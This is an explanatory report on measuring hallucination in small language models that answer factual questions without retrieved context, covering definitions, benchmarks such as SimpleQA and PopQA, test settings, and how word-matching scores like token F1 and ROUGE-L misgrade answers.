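# Hallucination in Small Language Models Answering Without Retrieved Context: Measurement and Failure Patterns

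## What it means for a small model to answer without context

A language model is a program that generates text, and it hallucinates when it states something false as fact. Small language models, those that fit on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card, often have to answer factual questions without a document, database or search tool. The model receives only the question, perhaps with some instructions, and must rely on what it learned in training. Researchers call this closed-book question answering, after exams that ban notes and textbooks.

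*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on facts that teachers of early reading need. One question asks for the Swahili term for the negated form of a verb, which is *ukanusho*. A model might give any of four replies. "Ukanusho" is correct. "The Swahili term is *kitenzi*" is just as fluent but is a hallucination, because *kitenzi* means "verb". "Swahili has its own grammatical vocabulary, and speakers negate a verb by changing its form" contains nothing false but doesn't give the term. It is a generic answer, one that is fluent and possibly entirely true but lacks the specific fact the question asked for. "I don't know the Swahili term" is an abstention, a reply that declines to answer or admits ignorance.

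The false reply is the most harmful of the three failures. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that a confident error gives readers no cue to check it, whereas expressed uncertainty warns them that the answer may be wrong. They therefore group hedged guesses ("I am not sure but maybe ...") with abstentions rather than hallucinations. Only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited define the term as a confident or plausible error, so two published figures for hallucination can count different things. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

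Generic answers fall between a bluff and an admission of ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast two answers to a question about a date, "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn". The vaguer answer is more likely to be true but of little use to someone who needs the day.

Small models seldom abstain, even when "I don't know" is one of the options. *Second Guess* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave multiple-choice questions to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then repeated the questions with "I don't know" as an option. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard academic test, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to another option. In several combinations of model and test, the model never chose "I don't know".

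### How a model answers from its parameters

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that determine its output. A 4-billion-parameter model has four billion of them. During training, the model processes a very large amount of text, and at each step an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. After training, the parameters stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

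To answer a question, the model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the question and its parameters it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. This continues until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer made of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is the product of the steps:

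P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

If training firmly linked Swahili negation to *ukanusho*, the model gives the first piece of that word a high probability and answers correctly. It doesn't need to look anything up because the association is spread through its parameters, rather than stored in a list where an entry for *ukanusho* is either present or absent. When the association is weak, the same computation still produces probabilities, but the pieces of another Swahili grammar word may get the highest ones.

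Kalai and colleagues give an example from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters. They asked it for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates, in July, June and January; the real date is in autumn. They trace such errors to the statistics of fitting a model to language, not to word-by-word generation as such.

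Training usually has two stages. The first produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing a worksheet. The second stage trains the model on requests and suitable responses, producing an instruction-tuned model, which treats a question as something to answer. Developers often release both versions at the same size, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which version produced it. All four models in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment were instruction-tuned.

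Most research on small models uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The common families are Qwen from Alibaba, Llama from Meta, Gemma from Google and Phi from Microsoft. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, treats "open source" and "open weights" as synonyms in its *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*. "Open weights" is more exact, since a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data private.

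### How small is small

No agreed number of parameters separates small models from large ones. Artificial Analysis ends its "tiny" class at 4 billion and its "small" class at 40 billion (*Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*). *Less Is More* (2026), a study of building a model into a mobile app, puts the usual limit at 3 billion. *Small Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys models between 100 million and 5 billion. Aravindan and Kejriwal set the boundary at 10 billion, and so does *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), which defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user. Under that definition, the boundary should rise as devices improve.

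Memory explains much of the disagreement. Lelièvre and colleagues estimate the memory a model needs as its number of parameters, times the bytes that store each one, plus 25% for everything else. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 alone take 8.1 gigabytes, according to *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026). That is more than most phones can spare. People therefore quantise models, which means storing each parameter less precisely, often in 4 bits. With an allowance for the operating system and other software, Lelièvre and colleagues arrive at these limits:

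| Device | Total memory | Share for the model | Bits per parameter | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level phone | 4 GB | 50% | 4 | 3.2 billion |
| Premium phone or tablet | 12 GB | 50% | 4 | 9.6 billion |
| High-end consumer graphics card | 32 GB | 85% | 8 | 21.8 billion |

These are estimates, since they ran no model on the devices. They also measured accuracy mostly at 16 bits, and expect the quantised versions that people would install to do worse.

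The 4 and 10 billion limits fall close to the first two rows. Speed also supports the 4 billion limit. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025), on physics teaching in poorer regions, found that few combinations of device and model above 4 billion parameters generate ten tokens a second, roughly the speed at which a conversation stops feeling slow. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) groups models below 32 billion parameters together. At 8 bits per parameter, the largest of these appear too big for the graphics card, but at 4 bits a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 20 gigabytes by the same formula, which fits, so the boundary depends on how much precision one will give up.

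Some models run faster by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, activates 5.1 billion parameters per token, but all 117 billion have to stay in memory, so Lelièvre and colleagues classify such models by their total parameter count.

Size matters more for recalling facts than for many other abilities. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Qwen3.5 27B had matched a version of GPT-5, OpenAI's much larger 2025 model, on a broad index of abilities. On AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge, the Qwen model scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10, where a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. A good general score is therefore weak evidence that a small model will answer factual questions correctly from memory.

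### False about the world, or false to a document

The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them factuality hallucination, where the output is factually incorrect, and faithfulness hallucination, where it departs from the prompt or from a supplied text. An output can have one error without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model answers 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the text.

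Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, bring both kinds under one definition by asking what a test treats as the truth. They break an answer y to a question x into its separate claims. Each claim c is true, false or unknown relative to a reference world W, under a policy P that settles conflicts between sources. The answer hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

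y hallucinates ⇔ there is a claim c in y such that T(x, c) = false, given W and P

When the task is to summarise a company's earnings report, W is the report. If the report says revenue missed expectations and the summary says it exceeded them, the summary contains a hallucination, even if revenue did exceed expectations. In closed-book answering, W is the real world, none of which is supplied to the model as it generates, so a hallucination is a false claim about the world. Liu and colleagues give the example of a reply that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels of alienation and surrealism. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize, and one false claim is enough to make the reply a hallucination. The vague reply about Swahili vocabulary contains no false claim, so it isn't a hallucination under this definition, and generic answers like it need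 a separate label.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a proposal to reserve "factuality" for truth about the world and "hallucination" for a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use. In closed-book answering, the only such evidence is the training text. Under this definition, a model that repeated a mistake from its training text would be wrong but not hallucinating. Deciding whether *kitenzi* is a hallucination would thus require searching that text, which developers of open-weight models often keep private. Checking an answer against the world requires only a reliable reference answer.

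Researchers also disagree about the word "hallucination". Some prefer "fabrication" or "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory with no intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" only for confident errors that persist even when the question is rephrased.

### Why people run small models without retrieval

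The usual remedy for missing knowledge is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. People do without it for several reasons, the most obvious being the lack of an internet connection. Lelièvre and colleagues consider classrooms in low- and middle-income countries, where a teacher may have a phone or tablet but no reliable internet. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, add ships, remote infrastructure, disaster response and defence. They consider hallucination most dangerous in such places because the user cannot check an answer elsewhere.

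Other users avoid online services for privacy reasons. A hospital or company may not want to send its questions to an outside provider, and data-protection law gives it another reason not to. Small models are also more efficient to run. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times more efficient, in delay, energy and computation, than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

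None of these reasons strictly rules out retrieval, since a device can store its own collection of documents. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis built such a system on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Preparing the passages for search took about 29 minutes on the device, and supplying five passages instead of three lowered the share of correct answers from 75% to 52%. Someone also has to assemble the documents and keep them current. A person who downloads a small model and starts asking questions gets closed-book answers by default.

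Researchers sometimes remove the context on purpose to measure what a retrieval system contributes. They compare the system's results with those of the same model when nothing is retrieved. This no-context baseline is a closed-book test, even when the study is about something else.

### From question to score

Measuring closed-book answers takes several steps. A researcher chooses a question and a reference answer, the answer taken as correct, such as *ukanusho*. The researcher then writes a prompt around the question, which may demand a single word or allow "I don't know", and the model generates its answer. A program, a person or a judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) compares the answer with the reference and labels it, usually as correct or wrong, sometimes with a separate label for abstention. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language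 Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with references both by matching the text and by checking agreement in meaning. Counting the labels gives a score, most simply accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Studies also report hallucination rates, but with different denominators. An error at any step carries through to the score. While developing their Swahili and English tests, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that many models kept giving the same answer to certain questions, and that it was a valid synonym missing from the reference list.

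## Questions, reference answers and prompts

Early closed-book tests reused questions that came with documents. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which gave closed-book question answering its name, trained a language model to answer such questions without the documents. TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two common sources of questions, began as reading tests with documents. PopQA, a later set, tests memory directly. None of the three was designed to measure hallucination, but all are useful for closed-book tests.

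### TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Each question came with about six documents in which a system had to find the answer. The answer key is the valuable part for closed-book testing. About 93% of the answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, so the key can also include Wikipedia's other names for the same person, place or thing. *Multi-Mention Learning for Reading Comprehension with Neural Cascades* (2017) reports an average of 16 aliases per answer. *What's in a Name?* (2021) compared scores with and without aliases on three question sets and found that aliases raised scores most on TriviaQA.

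Even a long list of reference answers omits some valid ones. Joshi and colleagues read 100 answers that their scoring had marked wrong. In three cases the reference answer was wrong, and in three more the system had given a valid answer that was not on the list. Another 12 answers were partly right, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars".

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki et al., 2019) uses real Google queries of eight words or more. An annotator received each query with a Wikipedia page and marked a short answer on the page if there was one. Real queries are often ambiguous. For example, one about the distance from Chardon, Ohio, to Cleveland doesn't specify whether by road or in a straight line. Four experts reviewed a sample of the short answers and judged 51% correct, 33% correct but debatable and 16% wrong. The development and test sets therefore have five annotations per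 question. A closed-book model isn't given the annotator's page, so it can produce a good answer that matches none of the five annotations.

PopQA adds a measure of how well known each question's subject is. It records the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, a rough guide to how often web text discusses the subject. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) built the dataset's 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. A template turns each fact into a question, and any object Wikidata lists for that subject and relation counts as correct.

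A model's score depends on which questions are chosen, including how popular their subjects are, as measured by page views. The 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an early open-weight model, answered 25% of all PopQA questions correctly, but only 16% of the 4,000 least popular ones. The 6-billion-parameter version answered 15% of those. The larger model would look much more knowledgeable than the smaller one on a test about famous subjects, but almost the same on a test about obscure ones. Models can also guess some answers. They often say "red" when asked for the colour of something, and a person's name may suggest their nationality, so a correct answer to such a question is weak evidence of knowledge.

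PopQA scores both a false answer and "I don't know" as zero. That suits a study of how much a model has memorised, but the score doesn't distinguish hallucination from abstention.

### How SimpleQA Verified repaired SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required each of its 4,326 questions to have one answer that would not change over time. For example, a writer could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. A second person then answered each question independently, and the question stayed only if the two answers matched.

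A third person answered 1,000 of the questions as a check for remaining faults. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. On inspection, 15 of these were grading mistakes, 13 were the third person's mistakes, and 28 were due to real faults in the test, giving an estimated error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, and for others reputable sources disagreed. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

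In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found further defects in the set. It was repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. It also leaned towards certain topics, and a third of its answers were dates. They cut the set to 1,000 questions in steps and tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each one. The table gives the F1 score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions that the model got right.

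| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Allow each source page only once | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Drop questions close in meaning | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Drop questions close in wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Drop questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Drop or correct non-numeric answers where sources conflict | 1,117 | 56.1% |
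| Drop numeric answers where sources conflict | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Keep the 1,000 hardest | 1,000 | 55.6% |

Repairing the references raised the same model's score from 54.0% to 58.4%. Part of that rise came from accepting a range of numbers. Counts up to 50 must still match exactly, but most medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1% and very large ones by about 5%. For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 is 8,282. The new rules accept any answer from 8,199 to 8,365, including 8,333, which the old rules marked wrong.

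Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because their sources conflicted. That is four times the fault rate Wei and colleagues had estimated. Earlier filtering probably explains part of the gap. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred those that three leading models had all answered wrongly. This preference tends to select faulty questions, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks the same as a hard one.

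Both versions of SimpleQA contain questions chosen to be hard for much larger systems, so a small model will get most of them wrong. If it answers 5% of 1,000 questions correctly, the margin of error from question sampling alone is about 1.4 percentage points either way (at 95% confidence), which is too wide to rank it against a model that scores 4%. SimpleQA is more useful for measuring what a small model does when it doesn't know the answer, because the model has hundreds of chances to abstain or make something up.

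### How AA-Omniscience generates its questions

Trivia questions about Colombian towns are a poor test of whether a model knows tax law. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Artificial Analysis built from material that professionals use. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The facts come from first-party documentation and other recognised publications, in up-to-date versions where these exist.

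An automated system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes, filters and revises the questions, and people review the output. The system checks for ambiguity and for questions that make sense only to someone who has the source. For example, the draft question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" was ambiguous because many cases have done so. The revised version is "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Adding the court and the year limits the answer to one case without revealing it.

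The system discarded other drafts that could not be repaired. One was about the last-modified date of the Python 3.13 documentation and tested knowledge of a web page rather than of programming. Another, about how much a copper mine would produce at a price of 70 cents per pound, was too ambiguous.

Automation makes the test easy to extend and update, but Jackson and colleagues warn that GPT-5's phrasing may favour models from the same family. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British, so a small model's result on the law questions is weak evidence of how it would handle Kenyan or Brazilian law.

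### What a domain test requires

A specialist question needs one correct answer, so it often has to specify a unit and a date. AA-Omniscience includes a question on the heating value of coal coke "in million Btu per short ton (to one decimal place)", so only 24.8 is fully correct. SimpleQA could keep its answers stable by using questions about fixed events, but questions on medicine, law or software often have to name the year or version because guidelines, statutes and programs change.

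The answer key must also include every variant that a practitioner would accept, and identifying those variants takes knowledge of the field. Lelièvre and colleagues' early keys lacked some valid synonyms. Under AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, "1.5" is wrong when the reference is version "1.5.0" of a software library. A programmer might find that too strict, or might think the question was specifically about the last digit.

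Finally, the test questions should be absent from the model's training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may repeat that answer, and its score will then overstate how well it can answer other questions in the field. The training data can still include the facts that the questions test. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a closed-book test of 2,104 questions and requires Wikipedia to support every answer, because most developers train on Wikipedia. A wrong answer then suggests that the model failed to learn or recall a fact that was probably in its training data.

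*NanoKnow* (2026) tested the nanochat models, whose training text is public, so it could check which answers appeared in that text. Models of every size were more accurate on questions whose answers appeared there. A test with many facts that the model never encountered therefore measures the coverage of its training data as much as its ability to recall.

### The case for open, expert-built tests

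Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that developers need tests they can run repeatedly in private, because otherwise they tune their models against public leaderboards. For example, one team in a 2015 image-recognition contest submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all other entrants combined. Norman and colleagues also want the questions, code and scores published so that others can find errors and contribute, and they want experts involved from the start.

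Their evidence for the last point is a small case study of 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political practitioner helped write the voting questions. The researchers wrote the medical ones themselves, and a physician answered them. They then scored the physician and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with automatic measures of hallucination, and the physician did considerably worse. He said he would cite "med school" if he had to, but doctors don't cite sources when talking to patients, which was one reason for his result.

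The study is too small to show how often this happens, and its measures did not simply check answers against a key. They also use a broader definition of hallucination than this report does, because Norman and colleagues include unverified claims stated without qualification. But the example exposes a fault in the questions, one of which asks whether joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers mean psoriatic arthritis. No doctor could know without tests, so the question has no single correct answer. A physician who helped write the questions could have pointed this out.

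Expert time often costs several hundred dollars an hour, and questions written for one specialty are of little use in another. Norman and colleagues argue that this expense is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that a good set of questions stays useful for many generations of models, until the science or law changes. They doubt that companies will pay for such sets and share them, because competitors would benefit too.

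Another drawback of publishing questions is that they end up in training data. Jackson and colleagues release only 10% of AA-Omniscience for this reason, and the FACTS test keeps half its questions private. But outsiders cannot check the hidden reference answers and must trust whoever runs the test. A public set for development and a hidden one for the final score is a reasonable compromise, provided that independent experts can inspect the hidden set.

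### NuclearQAv2, a specialist example

*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) is a nuclear engineering test of 1,239 questions, all from one textbook. An earlier test in the field had only 100 questions, all written by experts, and people graded the answers. Of the 1,239 questions, 750 are yes/no or true/false, 206 require a number and 283 require a word or short phrase. Experts wrote some of the yes/no questions, and the numeric ones come from the textbook's exercises. Llama 3 70B, a large open-weight model, generated the rest from the text, and the researchers removed unclear ones by hand.

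A typical short-phrase question asks for the name of nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons (isotopes), which requires only closed-book recall. Most of the numeric questions require calculation, so a wrong number may come from bad arithmetic instead of a missing fact.

An example from NuclearQAv2 shows how hard it is to write a complete question. It asks how many kilograms of natural uranium are needed to make enriched fuel containing 1 kilogram of uranium-235, and the reference answer is 200. The answer depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question doesn't state. NuclearQAv2 accepts numbers within 15% of the reference, here 170 to 230, which includes the answers under some of the reasonable assumptions. The same tolerance would be far too wide for a question about a physical constant.

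The number of questions in each category limits how precise its results can be. Yuchi and colleagues ran every model three times and report standard errors of at most 1.5 percentage points, which capture only the variation between runs. With 206 numeric questions and an accuracy near 50%, random variation in which questions were chosen adds a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

### Test conditions to report

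A model's results on the same questions can vary with the prompt and the software settings. Permission to abstain clearly affects hallucination. AA-Omniscience's prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. When Wei and colleagues studied models' confidence, they asked for a "best guess", which invites an answer to every question. Wrong-answer shares from the two prompts would not be comparable.

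Worked examples, which are sample questions and answers placed before the real question, show a model what kind of reply to give. They matter most for base models, which might otherwise continue with more questions. *When Not to Trust Language Models* gave its GPT-Neo models 15 examples but gave OpenAI's GPT-3 none, because the longer prompts would have cost more than $3,000. Differences between the two families' results could therefore come from the prompts as well as the models.

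Instruction-tuned models are trained with a chat template, a set of special markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Each model family has its own template. If a tester omits the markers or uses another family's, the input won't match the format used in instruction tuning, and the model may ramble or fail to stop. A report should therefore name the template and the model version.

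Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model assigns every possible token t a raw score z(t), and the software converts the scores to probabilities using the temperature T:

P(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σₛ exp(z(s)/T)

The sum runs over all tokens s in the vocabulary. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. At T = 1, it samples from its unmodified probabilities, so a repeated question may get a different answer. Wei and colleagues asked models each question 100 times at this temperature and found that the more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. When a model barely knows a fact, whether a single sampled answer is correct depends partly on chance, so a study should report the temperature and the number of runs.

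The report should also state the model's quantisation, because a 4-bit and a 16-bit copy usually share a name but have slightly different parameters, and their answers may differ too.

### How a correct answer becomes a recorded failure

Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, tested nine open-weight models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on 1,085 multiple-choice items. These were mostly tasks such as sorting and classifying, not factual recall, but the scoring rule is common in closed-book tests too. A reply earned a point only if it was both correct (c = 1) and in the required format, a single letter (f = 1):

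score = 1 if c = 1 and f = 1, otherwise 0

Most models followed the format almost perfectly, but Zephyr 3B followed it in only 89.7% of its replies and scored 54.2%. If every badly formatted reply contained the right answer, its accuracy would have been 64.5%. Marking badly formatted replies wrong makes sense when other software must read the output, but it is a misleading way to measure hallucination, because a correct answer in the wrong format isn't a false statement.

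A length limit can cause the same problem. When Cersosimo tested models after further training, the software stopped each reply after five tokens. A reply that began "Based on the information given, the answer is B" would end before the letter. Models that write out their reasoning first need a much higher limit.

For numeric questions, the code published with NuclearQAv2 cuts off the reply at the first line break or full stop, and it treats a decimal point as a full stop. A correct answer of 2.5 therefore becomes 2, which is 20% too low and counts as wrong, while 3.4 becomes 3 and still passes. The code also can't convert "200 kg" or "1,000" into a number, so it records both as failures.

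Formatting mismatches may have lowered some of the published scores. Mistral 7B, with 7 billion parameters, scored 38% on the yes/no and true/false questions. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the weaker results of small models to size and training, and Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, scored 72%. But a model that lacked the knowledge and only guessed should still score near 50%. The prompt for these questions required the answer inside a typesetting command, and a correct sentence such as "The statement is false" would not match the key. Anyone who keeps the raw replies can count these cases separately or rescore the replies with a program that accepts more answer formats.

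## Comparing answers with references by wording and similarity

The cheapest way to grade an answer is to have a program compare its wording with that of the reference answer. The program is fast and gives the same result every time. But a false answer can match the reference's wording more closely than a correct one does.

### Exact match and containment

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer after both are normalised, usually by converting them to lower case and removing punctuation and articles. "The Beatles." therefore matches "Beatles". Other variants must be included in the list of references. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of "Federal Bureau of Investigation", for which a model may write "the FBI" or "F.B.I." Normalisation reduces both to "fbi", but they match only if the list includes the abbreviation.

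Even a long list of reference answers doesn't help when a model answers in a full sentence. Containment handles this by accepting any answer that includes a reference answer or one of its aliases. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied how models with 3 to 32 billion parameters react when users question their answers, and graded the replies with a two-way version of containment. It accepts an answer that contains a reference as whole words or is itself contained in a reference, so it would accept "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars".

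The whole-word condition matters for numbers. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in models that handle both images and text, describes a looser rule that searches for the reference as a string of characters, so the answer "25 years" would match the reference "5 years". Both rules also favour long answers, because an answer that lists five names is more likely to include the right one than an answer that gives only one.

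Negation causes false acceptances too. "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" contains "Edward Hopper", so the program marks it correct when Hopper is the reference. In Tran's experiment, Mistral 7B answered 139 TriviaQA questions wrongly twice and was then given the correct answer in the next message. The containment check marked 72% of its subsequent replies correct, while a language model that read the replies in full marked 55% correct. When the answer was presented as a retrieved note, the figures were 71% and 25%. Mistral sometimes repeated the supplied answer only to reject it. The problem is probably smaller in ordinary closed-book tests, where a model has no particular reason to name the correct answer and then deny it.

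Stray text can cause the opposite error. Under Tran's settings, Llama 3 8B kept generating text after its answers, and the program missed correct answers that were joined to a leaked formatting marker. Removing the extra text changed 9 to 19% of the labels on the model's second replies.

### Token F1 and the permit example

Exact match and containment give only a yes or a no. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, which this method calls tokens. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 combines them:

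F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

If a question has several reference answers, the program keeps the highest F1 score. This F1 combines shares of words, while the F1 in SimpleQA Verified combines shares of questions.

Suppose the question is how long a permit lasts and the reference is "The permit is valid for five years."

| Answer | Type | Shared words | Token F1 |
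|---|---|---|---|
| The permit is valid for ten years | False | 6 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| The permit is subject to local rules | Generic | 3 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| It expires 60 months after issue | Correct | 0 | 0 |

If the program removes articles first, the top two scores become 5/6 (0.83) and 2/6 (0.33), and the order stays the same.

Token F1 ranks the false answer first and the correct one last, the reverse of what a useful score would do, because it gives every word the same weight. Only one word of the reference, "five", distinguishes the right period from the wrong one. A fluent answer is likely to repeat the other six words, and the false answer repeats all of them. The generic answer repeats only the beginning, while the correct answer gives the same period in different words. Longer references make the problem worse, since an answer that copies a 20-word reference and changes only the key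 word scores 0.95.

Shortening the reference to "five years" removes most of the surrounding words, but a wrong answer can still score as high as a correct one. "Ten years" scores 0.5 because it shares one of two words with the reference. The correct sentence "The permit is valid for five years" also scores 0.5 once the article is removed, because four of its remaining six words are not in the reference, so no cut-off can separate the two answers. Containment grades both correctly, but it still rejects "60 months" unless someone has listed that as an alias.

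### ROUGE-L and the length of the answer

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of scores for comparing computer-written summaries with human ones. Researchers later adopted one of them, ROUGE-L, for grading answers. It takes word order into account by finding the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

P = LCS / words in answer, R = LCS / words in reference

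ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)PR / (R + β²P)

The constant β sets the weight of recall, and with β = 1 the formula is the same as for F1. Word order can affect ROUGE-L but not token F1. "Brazil defeated France" has a token F1 of 1 against "France defeated Brazil", but a ROUGE-L of 1/3. The permit answers score the same as before because their shared words are in the same order.

Researchers choose a cut-off to turn the score into a label. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which examines how ROUGE affects research on hallucination detection, uses 0.3, following earlier work. With that cut-off, the false and generic permit answers both count as correct, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination.

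The most common errors in that study came from answer length. When the reference is "1813" and a model gives the year in a 12-word sentence about *Pride and Prejudice*, the answer scores 2/13, or 0.15. Any answer of six or more words scores below 0.3 against a one-word reference. But the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

*The Illusion of Progress* tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on closed-book questions, once with only an instruction to be brief and once with five worked examples added. The table compares their accuracy as scored by ROUGE-L and as judged by GPT-4o mini.

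| Model and prompt | Natural Questions, ROUGE-L | Natural Questions, judge | TriviaQA, ROUGE-L | TriviaQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 24.2% | 43.2% | 58.8% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five examples | 28.1% | 29.2% | 63.7% | 69.4% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 7.8% | 39.0% | 29.0% | 64.8% |
| Mistral 7B, five examples | 20.9% | 35.8% | 53.8% | 69.7% |

The study counts refusals as hallucinations, so Mistral's hallucination rate on Natural Questions without examples is 92% under ROUGE-L and 61% under the judge. Adding examples more than doubled its accuracy under ROUGE-L but slightly lowered it under the judge. The examples evidently led Mistral to write shorter answers rather than recall more facts.

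The judge also makes mistakes, but when three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, their labels agreed much better with the judge's than with ROUGE's (0.72 against 0.14 on the study's measure of agreement). The researchers had picked answers on which the two methods conflicted, so these figures exaggerate how often ROUGE is wrong overall.

### BERTScore and embeddings

Scores based on matching words give no credit for synonyms. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERTScore*, illustrate this with the reference "The weather is cold today". "It is freezing today" is close in meaning, but "The weather is sunny today" shares more words with the reference and gets a higher score.

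BERTScore compares embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model computes for a token from the token and the text around it. BERTScore uses an encoder such as BERT, which turns text into embeddings rather than continuing it. Training tends to give similar embeddings to tokens that occur in similar contexts, so those of "cold" and "freezing" should be close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

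BERTScore finds the most similar reference token for each token in the answer and averages these similarities to get precision. It does the same for each token in the reference to get recall, then combines the two into F1 as before. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, where it matched human ratings more closely than existing scores did.

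In closed-book answers, the difference between right and wrong is often one name or number. "Five" and "ten" occur in much the same contexts, so swapping them should lower a BERTScore only a little. *The Illusion of Progress* used AUROC to measure how well several scores separate short factual answers that its judge called correct from those it called wrong. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For answers generated without worked examples, BERTScore reached 0.77 for Llama and 0.73 for Mistral, while ROUGE, a simpler comparison, reached 0.88 and 0.83.

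### Similarity scores need a baseline

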